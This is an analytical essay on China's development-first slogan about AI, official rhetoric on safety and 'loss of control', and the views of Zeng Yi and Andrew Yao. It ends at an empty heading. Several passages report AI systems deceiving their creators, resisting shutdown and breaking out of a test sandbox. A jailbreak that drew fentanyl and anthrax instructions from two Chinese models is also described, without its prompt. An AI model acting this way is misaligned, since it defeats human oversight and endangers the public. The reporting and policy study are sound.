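# "Not developing is the greatest insecurity": China's development-first argument and its AI safety advocates

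## What the slogan means and the case for putting development first

When applied to artificial intelligence, the Chinese slogan "Not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全) means that falling behind would endanger China more than the technology itself does. Some of the country's leading AI scientists disagree. Zeng Yi, who works on AI ethics and governance, argued in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) that safety should be the top priority, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, also warns that people could lose control of advanced systems. Senior officials say that development and safety support each other, which leaves open what should happen when the two conflict.

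### One word for safety and security

Much of the slogan's force comes from the word *anquan* (安全), which covers both safety, meaning freedom from accidental harm, and security, meaning protection from enemies and attack. It appears in the Chinese terms for both food safety (*shipin anquan*) and national security (*guojia anquan*). The slogan ends in *bu anquan*, literally "not *anquan*", so "the greatest danger" would also be a defensible translation. "Insecurity" suggests the national-security sense, which seems to be what most people who argue this way have in mind.

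A Politburo meeting in February 2025 shows how easily *anquan* can cover both "safety" and "security". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, the Communist Party's top two dozen officials put AI risks in the same category as disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety, and cybersecurity. Translating that list into English takes both words. Translators also differ over which word to use for AI itself. Concordia AI refers to the "AI Safety Governance Framework" from TC260, China's national cybersecurity standards committee. But "security" appears in the English title of *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, by Fudan University researcher Yao Xu (姚, 2025), which discusses the Chinese policy of giving equal weight to development and *anquan*.

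Chinese speakers distinguish the senses of *anquan* by context or by adding a modifier, as in *guojia anquan* ("national security"), but the slogan has no modifier. Someone who asks whether AI is *anquan* may want to know whether a system could hurt people by accident or stop obeying them, or whether a foreign rival with better AI could hurt China. A measure that reduces one of these risks can increase the other. A speaker who uses *anquan* alone can move from the first risk to the second without seeming to change the subject.

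### Who has applied the slogan to AI

The earliest known use of the slogan about AI comes from Zhou Hongyi, founder of the cybersecurity company 360 Security Technology. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that studies technological risks to humanity, published an open letter asking developers to pause work for at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. Zeng Yi signed it, as Shen (沈, 2023) reported in the Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Bao*. Zhou responded on 30 March with a post on the social media platform Weibo. *AI development 'should not stop', as new industrial revolution could emerge* (2023), a Global Times report, translates him as saying that he was in the security business himself but firmly believed that "the greatest risk to security is the lack of development". Liu (2023), in *360 Security Group founders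 says it's too early to worry about risks*, rendered the post as a claim that not developing these models would be the biggest risk to security. Both reports give Zhou's words only in English, so they document the idea, but his Chinese wording may have differed somewhat from the slogan's.

Zhou argued that large language models would start a new industrial revolution. They would raise productivity and, with it, national competitiveness, so China had to catch up. He also argued that it was too early to worry about the risks because Chinese companies were about two years behind GPT-4.

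Zhou thought AI was dangerous. A month before, according to Shi (2023), in *ChatGPT Could Threaten Mankind in Two or Three Years*, he had predicted that ChatGPT would probably develop a self-awareness that threatened the human race. Jiang, in *Qihoo 360 founder says call by tech experts for pause in AI*, quoted more of the Weibo post, including a forecast that GPT-6 to GPT-8 would become conscious and even evolve into a new species. Zhou added that nobody had a definitive answer to the security challenges of AI. He still considered standing still the greater danger, so his development-first view did not rest on doubts about AI risk.

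Zhou Hongyi's position also changed. By November 2024, he ranked China's large-model industry among the world's leaders, though short of chips and data, in an interview with Ren and Yang (任 and 杨, 2024), *360集团创始人周鸿祎：把握六大应用场景 走专业大模型之路*. On that assessment, "too early to worry" was no longer a good reason. Huanqiu (环球网) reported in *2025上合组织论坛:周鸿祎提出"以模制模"应对AI安全挑战* (2025) that at a forum in May 2025 he asked regulators to guarantee anquan first and, on that condition, to leave enough room for innovation.

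The closest match to the Chinese wording is much more recent. It appears in the headline of an interview with the scientist and educator Gong Ke, *对话龚克：AI发展必须与安全统一，不发展才是最大的不安全* (2026), which the business news outlet Caixin (财新网) published on 28 October 2026. The headline makes two claims, that AI development must be unified with safety and that not developing is the greatest insecurity. It adds the emphatic word 才 to the slogan. Two weeks earlier, about 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had called for an international body to coordinate safeguards and incident reporting for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. According to Caixin's summary, Gong thinks nobody should demand absolute safety and stand still for the sake of it. He wants governance that adapts quickly, ethical rules that engineers build into their designs, and monitoring over a system's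 whole life. This position is much milder than the second half of the headline, whose wording may be an editor's rather than Gong's.

Officials have said similar things without using the slogan. Chen Gang, the Party secretary of the Guangxi region, told a meeting of Chinese and Southeast Asian AI ministers in September 2026 that risk was no reason to give up developing AI and that they had to learn to use both the accelerator and the brake, according to Phoenix (凤凰网), in *我们不能因为有风险而放弃人工智能的发展，要学会既'踩油门'又'踩刹车'* (2026). This claim is weaker than the slogan, since hardly anyone in the dispute wants China to give up AI altogether. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, also spoke of brakes at Davos in January 2025, but his point was that a driver needs them to go fast. Xi Jinping used the image of a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily in a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, as reported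 by Xinhua (新华社), in *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026).

None of the known uses of the slogan about AI comes from a top leader or an official document. Such a use may exist, but unless one is found, the slogan is better described as an argument made by a few prominent technologists than as a statement of policy.

### What the Party's own doctrine adds

The slogan does resemble authoritative Party language. Xi has called development "the key to solving all our economic and social problems". The phrase appears in *The Total National Security Paradigm: A Study Outline*, a 150-page manual that the Party's propaganda department and the office of its National Security Commission sent to Party committees across the country in 2022. The Center for Strategic Translation has published the relevant chapter in English as *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security*.

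The chapter sets out the integration of development and security (统筹发展和安全), the doctrine that officials must pursue both goals together. Xi had described it as a core part of his security thinking by 2014. It gained weight in October 2020, when the Central Committee wrote it into the guiding principles for the next five-year plan, according to Jie (节) in *理论视野下的安全与发展*. Under the doctrine, officials should use development to strengthen security, because a rich and technically advanced country is harder to hurt, and use security to protect development, because unrest or a foreign embargo can wipe out the gains.

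The second direction was the newer lesson for many of them. For decades, the editors explain, the Party judged local leaders largely by local economic growth. Rapid growth brought corruption, pollution and inequality, and the world economy later became less welcoming to Chinese exports. The manual therefore keeps development as the Party's "top priority" but warns that economic growth and better living standards are not everything, nor the only source of popular support. Under this doctrine, an official should not approve a dangerous project just because it will raise output.

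On technology, however, the same writers are much closer to the slogan. They warn of "strangleholds" (卡脖子), points in a supply chain where a foreign power can cut Chinese firms off from something they need, and call these the Achilles' heel of China's huge economy. They say scientific and technological self-reliance will decide the state's "capacity for survival and development", and that a country that cannot innovate will lose out in global competition.

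Both sides of the AI dispute can therefore quote the doctrine. Safety advocates can cite its rejection of growth at any cost, and development-first advocates can cite its passages on survival. The doctrine does not specify how to weigh the two, so officials cannot use it to decide how many months of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. The Center for Strategic Translation's editors also find it hard to tell whether the security arguments in the manual are the real grounds for its economic policies or later justifications for them, since talk of peril may be the easiest way to move a reluctant bureaucracy. The same doubt applies when a technology executive says that national security requires more of his company's products.

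### The argument in steps

The slogan is only a conclusion. A full version of the argument behind it goes roughly like this:

1. A country that lags in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time, comes to depend on the countries that lead, and they can use that dependence against it.
2. Strict safety rules make a country lag.
3. So strict safety rules make the country less secure.

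The first step of the argument has the best evidence. The United States and its allies restrict exports of advanced chips to China, which is a stranglehold in the manual's sense. Xi responded at a Politburo study session in April 2025 by calling for an "independent and controllable" ecosystem of AI hardware and software, according to the timeline in MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The constraint was still shaping the industry a year later. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes Chinese developers building around a shortage of computing power. A defender of the slogan can fairly add that this harm has already happened, while loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system) is still a forecast.

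Chinese academic writing also links AI to national power. Mo (莫, 2024), in *大语言模型对国家安全的挑战与应对*, calls large language models a new focus of global technological competition, then describes the threats they pose to data security, cultural security and social stability. Mo's remedy is to speed up a home-grown innovation ecosystem that China controls. Building its own models would deal with foreign control of them, but not obviously with the harms that any model can do, whoever built it.

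The argument is stronger if rivals will not stop. Zhou wrote in 2023 that the evolution of AI no longer depended on anyone's individual will. If that is right, a Chinese slowdown would add little safety, because others would still build nearly the same dangerous systems, and China would have less influence over them and fewer means of defence.

Still, the chip controls support less of the argument than they seem to. They show that dependence is dangerous, but China's safety rules did not cause its dependence on foreign chips, and relaxing them would not produce more chips. The best reply is that compliance uses computing power, which matters most to a developer that is short of it. This reply has some force, but how much depends on how much computing power the rules take up, and so on the second step of the argument.

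The second step is an empirical claim that isn't obviously true even in principle, and the slogan includes no evidence for it. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who works on AI governance, gives a reason to expect the reverse, that a country can fall behind by having too few rules. He argues in Schwarzman College's (苏世民书院) *薛澜* that if developers ignore small problems, they can pile up until the whole of society opposes the technology and it can develop no further.

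The problem with the third step is that anquan means both "safety" and "security". In English, the conclusion reads "strict safety rules make the country less secure". This is clearly a trade-off, so a reader will naturally ask how much safety the country gives up and how much security it gets. In Chinese, the conclusion becomes "strict anquan rules reduce anquan". The policy then sounds self-defeating, so there seems to be nothing to weigh. The word "greatest" in the slogan has the same effect because it implies that every kind of danger has been compared, but the first two steps concern only the danger from stronger rivals.

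A defender of the view could answer that the overlap is real, not just a matter of wording. For example, Zhou later proposed "using models to govern models" (以模制模), in which security companies would train AI models to defend against attacks on other AI systems and against those systems' errors. Progress in AI would then supply the tools for making AI safe. A more principled answer is that the Party deliberately counts every threat to the country as a matter of anquan, and that a government has to compare unlike dangers when it divides up money and attention.

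Both answers have merit, but neither shows that not developing is the greatest insecurity. The value of models that catch errors and attacks is a reason to develop those models, but a much weaker reason to make all models more capable as fast as possible. A government that puts all dangers on one list still has to estimate how large each one is. Loss of control is the hard case for the slogan. A lead over the United States would protect China from American pressure but not from a Chinese system that its own developers could not shut down, and if that risk grows with capability, the leading country would face it first.

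### A security essay that reaches a different conclusion

In December 2024 the head of office at a national security research centre published an essay on AI in the journal *Contemporary China and World*. The centre belongs to the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with close ties to the national security authorities. According to Concordia AI's summary, the essay lists developing more slowly than other countries as a danger, alongside AI systems' vulnerability to attack, the difficulty of explaining what they do, deepfakes, AI-assisted cyberattacks and social disruption.

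That last item is the core of the development-first view, and here it comes from the part of the Chinese system with the most reason to take it seriously. Yet the essay rejects "development first, governance later" as untenable. It calls for stronger early governance alongside technological progress, and recommends keeping AI from people who would use it to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, making models easier to interpret, and setting up an international AI institution under the United Nations. Concordia AI takes this as a sign that some Chinese security experts want both international cooperation on safety and technological parity with the United States.

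So a writer can accept the broad meaning of anquan and agree that lagging is dangerous without accepting the slogan, which also claims that lagging outweighs every other risk on the list. The essay treats lagging as one risk among several. It acknowledges that scientific innovations could set off catastrophes and repeats the standard formula that AI must be "safe, reliable, and controllable", but it does not explicitly discuss how people might lose control of an AI system.

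## Ding Xuexiang's brakes remark and the official language of balance

Ding Xuexiang made his remark about brakes a month after the CICIR essay. As executive vice premier, he is the highest-ranking deputy to Premier Li Qiang. Concordia AI counts him among China's top seven leaders because he sits on the Politburo Standing Committee. He also heads the Party's Central Science and Technology Commission, so AI falls within his portfolio.

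### What Ding said at Davos

Ding spoke at the World Economic Forum on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second term began. His prepared speech was about multilateralism. He made his remarks on AI afterwards, in answer to questions from the forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025).

In the official English readout, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding says that AI can drive development but may also become a source of risks, and that China wants the right balance between development and security. He compares this to driving on an expressway, where a driver won't feel safe pressing the gas pedal unless he is sure the brake works. He adds that China is developing AI mainly to modernise its economy and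 improve its people's lives, that it will not engage in "excessive international competition", and that it already has robust regulatory systems.

Ding also warned that disorderly competition between countries would become a "gray rhino", a highly probable threat that people neglect. He wanted the United Nations to play the central role in writing rules for AI, and pointed to its record on nuclear safety and biosecurity. With good rules, he said, AI could become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's box". He added that China was sharing its science with developing countries so that innovation would not become "a game reserved for rich countries and rich people".

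The readout is a paraphrase. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published what it called a transcript, but it is also mostly in the third person. The differences between the English versions matter a little. In the readout, the driver needs to know that the brake is "functional". In Geopolitechs, Concordia AI and Cao (2025), *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance*, the driver worries about whether the brakes are under control, which shifts attention from the equipment to the driver. The competition that China will avoid is "excessive" in the readout, "unrestrained" in Geopolitechs and "reckless" in Concordia AI's translation.

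A more substantial difference concerns whether the race has already begun. In the readout, Ding warns of what will happen if countries "are left to descend into" disorderly competition, which suggests that the race is still to come. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American non-profit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, quotes the English from a C-SPAN recording. In that version, Ding warns against allowing "this reckless competition among countries to continue", which implies that the race is already under way.

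Xinhua's English report included Ding's cave, box and rhino metaphors but left out the one about brakes, which its editors evidently did not consider the main news.

### What the metaphor answers

Ding's comparison is a reply to the second step of the argument behind the slogan, that strict safety rules make a country fall behind. No sensible driver would take a car without brakes onto an expressway, so in practice the car isn't fast. Similarly, a hospital won't use a diagnostic model it doesn't trust, and a government that can't handle a small accident may respond to the first one by banning a whole class of products. Safety measures can therefore speed up the use of AI.

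This is plausible for adoption, which Ding presented as the purpose of Chinese AI. It is less convincing for frontier development. A laboratory that spends an extra month testing a model releases it a month later, and any trust it earns may not make up for the delay if a rival releases a better one first.

The metaphor also leaves unclear when to brake. Ding was explaining why a country should have brakes, which is an easier question. Drivers brake when they see a red light or a queue of traffic, but Ding gave no equivalent for AI. Suppose a company finds that its new model sometimes tries to avoid being shut down during tests. It could delay the release by a week, retrain the model or abandon it. All three count as braking, and the metaphor doesn't help the company choose.

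Taken literally, though, Ding's sentence implies that a driver who isn't sure of the brakes should not accelerate. Someone who believes that nobody yet knows how to control the most advanced AI could quote him in favour of slowing down. Ding avoided that conclusion by saying that China was confident in its ability to manage the technology. Much then depends on whether the means to control the most advanced systems exist, and he offered no evidence that they do.

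Ding's brakes metaphor also fits awkwardly with the word "balance", which he used just before it. Balancing two things implies that more of one can mean less of the other, but if brakes let a driver go faster, more safety means more speed. Concordia AI reads Ding as rejecting the idea that development and safety contradict each other. But six months later, Li Qiang spoke at the 2025 World AI Conference (WAIC), a government-backed event held every July in Shanghai. He said that how to balance development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society", according to the Taipei Times (2025), which suggests he thought the two can conflict.

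### From the stop button to "loss of control"

Other officials have come closer to saying that AI development may sometimes have to stop. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council, as MIRI records, that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments", though he did not define those moments.

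Li Qiang used a firmer image at Davos in January 2024, a year before Ding, when he said there should be "a red line that must not be crossed", as quoted in AFP's *China premier says 'red line' needed in AI development* (2024). According to Caixin Global (2024), he added that people must control the machines and not the other way round. Unlike a brake, a red line implies a place to stop. But Li based the red line on the need to steer AI towards "the progress of humanity", which an engineer couldn't test a model against.

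The language became more authoritative in July 2024, when the Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's research, Ng described this as one of the strongest public signals of concern at the top of the Chinese system. The official study materials, which Xi Jinping co-edited, called for anticipating risks and acting early to keep them as small as possible.

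In April 2025 Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, the first since 2018. His remarks on chips and self-reliance supported the case for development, but he also said that AI brought "unprecedented risks and challenges" and asked for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* identifies this as the Chinese government's first use of the phrase about AI, and calls the list of systems one of the most specific discussions of safety mechanisms in a high-level document.

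Specialists disagreed about how much had changed. In *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment called the speech Xi's most direct acknowledgement so far of concerns about AI safety. Helen Toner of Georgetown University was struck by how little was new. The readout did not mention large language models or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, two members of Concordia AI's circle, concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position. They also pointed out that Xi had described no concrete risk scenario, so it was unclear which dangers he meant.

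Zheng Nanning, a computer vision scientist who had said little in public about large models, briefed the Politburo that day. Three months later he told the 2025 WAIC that AI that controls its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). Whether he had told the Politburo the same thing is not public. Li's speech at that conference made many of the same points as his 2024 speech there, though the government did not publish his full remarks.

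Xi went further in his keynote at the next WAIC, on 17 July 2026. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the official text, repeats the call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and adds that these should keep AI "always under human control". Near the end, Xi says that governance must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German research institute on China, explains that "controllable" (可控) can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, which makes it nearly as broad as anquan. "Loss of control" (失控) is more informative because it is narrower, and it probably refers to AI systems going wrong. Arcesati doesn't know of Xi using the phrase about AI specifically before, although he had raised the same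 danger in January 2026 when discussing future technologies in general. She still doubts that the leadership is worried about alignment, meaning whether an AI system's goals match those its developers intended.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), kept the phrase "always under human control" but left out the sentence on loss of control. The omission may mean little, since the summary also left out Xi's comparison of AI to a fine horse.

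Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offered DigiChina an explanation for the change of tone. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. As the models approached the frontier, safety became more pressing and also useful for winning over foreign customers and governments. If Lu is right, some officials had reasoned much as Zhou Hongyi did in 2023, and they found that argument less convincing as China caught up.

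Xi also asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI, and to oppose putting one country's security above that of others. Fortune (2026) linked this to American-led restrictions that have cut China off from some of the most advanced technologies. Xi was objecting to a government that invokes its own security to hold back another country's development, which is consistent with his own Party's practice of treating almost every kind of danger as a matter of national security. He made the complaint directly after demanding human control, in the same paragraph of the keynote, so he named both of the dangers in the dispute over the slogan without ranking them.

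### How much to read into the words

Concordia AI's interpretations are influential abroad because few other organisations follow Chinese AI safety so closely in English. Besides its newsletter, it publishes *State of AI Safety in China*, a report on policy, technical research, expert opinion and company practice. The 2025 edition covers May 2024 to June 2025, which includes Ding's remark and the April study session. Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition in its newsletter on 14 July, three days before Xi's keynote. The organisation also works in the field it reports on. It and the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab wrote a framework for managing severe AI risks, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed a 2025 statement in which Chinese and foreign scientists warned that future systems might escape human control.

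It interpreted Ding's vocabulary as showing "a heightened sense of concern". Nobody at his level had previously applied "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" to the international AI race. Top officials rarely call a specific risk a "gray rhino", and when they did so in finance, government action tended to accompany it. *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, instead treats the remarks as a restatement of existing positions, with the unspoken message that China's AI policy is not America's.

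The two readings are compatible if Ding put an old position in stronger words. Concordia AI itself noted that the remarks were consistent with China's usual emphasis on cooperation and its criticism of American export controls. The finance precedent is suggestive, but it concerns a domestic problem, which Beijing could regulate by itself, unlike an international race. The rhino in Ding's remark was the race, not an AI system that escapes its developers, so the remark is better evidence of worry about rivalry than about loss of control.

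Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, raises a more serious objection. He argues that when Chinese officials speak of AI safety, foreigners wrongly assume that both sides mean the same thing. His main evidence is a set of Chinese standards released in March 2025. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top, and require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. One of the bodies that helped draft the standards also helped write sample questions, sold as a supplement, in which the democratisation of Taiwan counts as "undermining national unity".

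Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Those from Zhipu and DeepSeek replied with stock statements about the government's good work. Alibaba's recommended both government-sponsored programmes and others. So a model can pass as *anquan* in China partly by not answering a harmless question.

This is good evidence that political control is central to official "safety". It doesn't show that the Party cares about nothing else, since a regulator can test for both forbidden opinions and help with weapons. In a later article for the China Media Project, Colville tested the second kind of safeguard. Using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier, he got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give accurate instructions for making fentanyl and anthrax. He accused groups "like" Concordia AI of amplifying official promises,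 and predicted that Beijing would put "China first, not safety first" when the two conflicted. His tests show that two leading models had poor safeguards in late 2025, but they don't establish why. He acknowledges that models anyone can download are especially hard to protect against misuse.

Concordia AI and its critic hold similar views of the existing rules. Ng said in her talk that Chinese regulation had so far focused on social stability and data security. She argued that regulators could use existing tools, such as the self-assessments developers must submit, to address more extreme risks if they became worried about them. Colville expects political priorities to prevail. Human Rights in China (2026) cites a July 2026 study that found political requirements increasingly embedded in the technical standards for generative AI.

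The content rules are also hard to reconcile with the slogan. Before a company can legally launch a public chatbot in China, it has to file the model with the internet regulator and meet its standards. The government has accepted the delay and expense this causes, even while it worries about falling behind. Officials are therefore already willing to slow companies down to control political content. Xi's words about loss of control would matter most if they led officials to hold back a commercially valuable model because its developers could not reliably control it.

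## The case made by Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao

Zeng Yi asked companies to hold back their models in 2023, when he signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. He already led a laboratory on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and sat on China's national committee on AI governance. He later joined the United Nations' advisory body on AI. He now heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and by July 2026 he also held a chair at Renmin University.

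Andrew Yao has even more prestige. Chen (陳, 2026), in *知彼知己–姚期智*, traces his path from Shanghai, where he was born in 1946, through Taiwan and Harvard to a chair at Princeton. In 2000 he won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, partly for work that underlies modern cryptography. In 2004 he left Princeton for a full-time post at Tsinghua, and he later gave up his American citizenship. Graduates of the "Yao Class", the undergraduate programme he founded there, work at OpenAI, Google and Baidu. Xi Jinping praised him in a public letter in June 2024.

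According to MIRI, both men help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. Neither could easily be dismissed as hostile to Chinese technology.

### Why Zeng wanted a pause

When Shen asked Zeng in May 2023 why he had signed the letter, he answered that generative AI could turn a potential risk into a real one within weeks. Companies were rushing to build large models, and few of them said how they would prevent harm. A pause would give them time to think and fix some of the problems first. He didn't expect six months to be enough, but he thought it would be better than no preparation. He considered the threat from AI as important as climate change, and possibly more urgent.

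Zeng signed even though he did not think GPT-4 was intelligent. He described such models as tools that process information and merely seem intelligent. In *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, an essay that the Global Times published in June 2023, Zeng (2023) describes two ways in which AI could threaten human survival. In the long run, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) might regard people as people regard ants, and compete with them for resources. The nearer danger comes from AI's lack of understanding, which could lead it to make an error that no human would foresee. It doesn't know what a person or death is, so it couldn't recognise that it was putting lives at risk, and the people in charge might not notice in time. Zeng thought this near-term danger far more pressing.

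A few days earlier he had also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), which puts the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The near-term argument doesn't depend on who is ahead, so it also counters Zhou Hongyi's claim that China's lag made it too early to worry. A weak model can still make a fatal mistake if someone connects it to the wrong machinery. But Zeng doesn't explain the sequence of events by which such an error would end in extinction rather than a terrible accident. His concrete examples, which include autonomous weapons and disinformation that sets people against each other, don't explain it either.

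Zeng took the argument to the UN Security Council on 18 July 2023, where Zhang Jun also spoke of a stop button. MIRI quotes Zeng as saying "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind". He thought finding such reasons might take decades, so a six-month pause looks more like a first step than a solution.

His view has hardly changed since. In April 2026 he told a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders that nobody had a practical way to prevent superintelligence from causing catastrophe. On 4 July he told the World Peace Forum in Beijing that the risk of AI replacing people and causing their extinction had always existed, the news site Guancha reported in *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (观察者网, 2026).

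### What Zeng would prohibit, and for how long

Of the documents Zeng clearly signed, only the 2023 letter has a definite time limit. It applied to all the leading laboratories, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly.

His later position is less definite. On 9 January 2026 the Party's main newspaper published his conversation with its commentator Peng Fei as *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (roughly, "Why the world is paying attention to artificial superintelligence") (People's Daily, 2026). A new open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence had prompted the conversation. China Daily ran English excerpts in February under the sharper title "Better slow than sorry".

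Zeng told Peng that developers should not lower safety guardrails for fear of weakening a model. He said that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent "the reckless development of superintelligence in the absence of rules". He concluded that it was better "to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety than to chase quick results that might be irreversible. He did not say how long the slowdown should last, at what level of capability it should begin or who would decide that the foundation was solid. His wording does not rule out developing superintelligence once there are rules.

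Zeng is stricter about how people use the AI they already have. At the World Peace Forum he argued that nobody could ever build an AI that was mathematically guaranteed to be safe, so people should never let AI make decisions for them. In his account, loss of control begins when people want to hand over their responsibility. In *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, the slides for another talk, he puts "human redlines" next to the ones for AI and insists that people keep meaningful control. Taken literally, a rule against letting AI decide would exclude many of the agents that companies now sell, and would probably cost the industry more than a six-month pause.

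### Yao and the red lines

Yao has made his case mainly through joint statements, and his own warnings are short. At the 2024 WAIC he said humanity could be "eliminated" if nobody acted, and in June 2025, as MIRI records, he said large models "will deceive people" once they are intelligent enough.

In October 2023 Yao and three colleagues convened the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior Chinese and Western scientists. His co-convenors were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Yaqin, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua. Russell's research centre, CHAI, announced the result in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The scientists wanted governments to define red lines (behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must never show) and to have any system that crossed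 one shut down at once. That autumn Yao and other Chinese academics also called for compulsory registration and audits of advanced systems, and for developers to spend 30 per cent of their research budgets on safety.

The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which warned of catastrophic or even existential risks "within our lifetimes". According to IDAIS, the signers wanted to prohibit the development of systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Yao and Zeng both signed. So did Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, whose companies would have to obey the rules.

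Red lines are much easier to reconcile with the development-first view than a pause, which stops an activity for a time whatever the results. Under red lines, a company can train models as fast as it likes, provided the models don't have the forbidden abilities.

The difficulty is proving that a system would not cross the lines. In Venice in September 2024, the scientists proposed that developers should have to prove this to their own national authorities, much as a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* gave an international body the job of setting standards and, over time, checking that each country enforced them.

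By the Shanghai meeting in July 2025, the signers thought this proof was becoming harder to get. Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. Concordia AI points out that earlier IDAIS statements had mostly placed such risks in the future. The signers asked for testing before and after release, red lines that other countries could verify, and research into systems that are safe by design. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* does not list Zeng as a signer, although he had signed the previous three statements. Nothing suggests that he disagreed, and he may not have attended.

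If models can deceive the people who test them, passing a test is weaker evidence that a model is safe. A regulator who took the Shanghai evidence seriously might have to refuse approval until better tests existed. In practice, that would be a pause, even if no one had formally decided on one.

One of the Beijing signers' lines would have prohibited the development of systems that could be used for cyberattacks, but such systems already exist. In July 2026 OpenAI admitted that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models (China News Service [中国新闻网], *人工智能安全风险凸显*, 2026).

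The most recent meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). Yao signed again, but the subject had shifted towards misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the main warning that, within a year, people with little technical skill and no state backing would have some of a state's cyberattack capabilities. Biological misuse would follow soon after. Loss of control now came last, among broader future challenges. Governments may find this agenda easier to accept, since neither Beijing nor Washington wants such attackers to succeed.

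### Who signed the 2025 prohibition

The open letter behind Zeng's People's Daily interview was the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025. Its signers want a prohibition on developing superintelligence that is not lifted before there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". They set no end date. More than 71,000 people have signed.

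The Future of Life Institute announced in its newsletter that Yao had signed the statement. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* also names Zhang Yaqin as a signatory. The newsletter lists a company executive called Peng Zhang, who is probably the head of Zhipu AI. If so, the chief executive of one of China's leading developers has endorsed a ban on the most ambitious technology his industry could build. It is less clear whether Zeng signed. He discussed the statement sympathetically, but the English text of his interview does not mention that he signed it.

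On paper, Yao has endorsed the more drastic measure, because his prohibition could last for decades and Zeng's pause was for six months. But the prohibition applies to something that nobody is known to have built, while the pause would have stopped work already under way. The statement also gives no test for when an ordinary training run becomes an attempt at superintelligence, so a company that releases a slightly better model every few months might never reach an obvious place to stop.

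Russell, who also signed the call for a prohibition, described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures and "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" in a press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. On that reading, Yao has consistently held since 2023 that developers may proceed when they can show that their systems are safe.

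If Zeng is right that no AI can ever be completely safe, a strict reading of the first condition would make the prohibition permanent. A looser reading would need a number, or at least a standard, for how much safety is enough, and the signers didn't offer one. Gong Ke's objection to demanding absolute safety therefore has some force.

### Better tests or a better character

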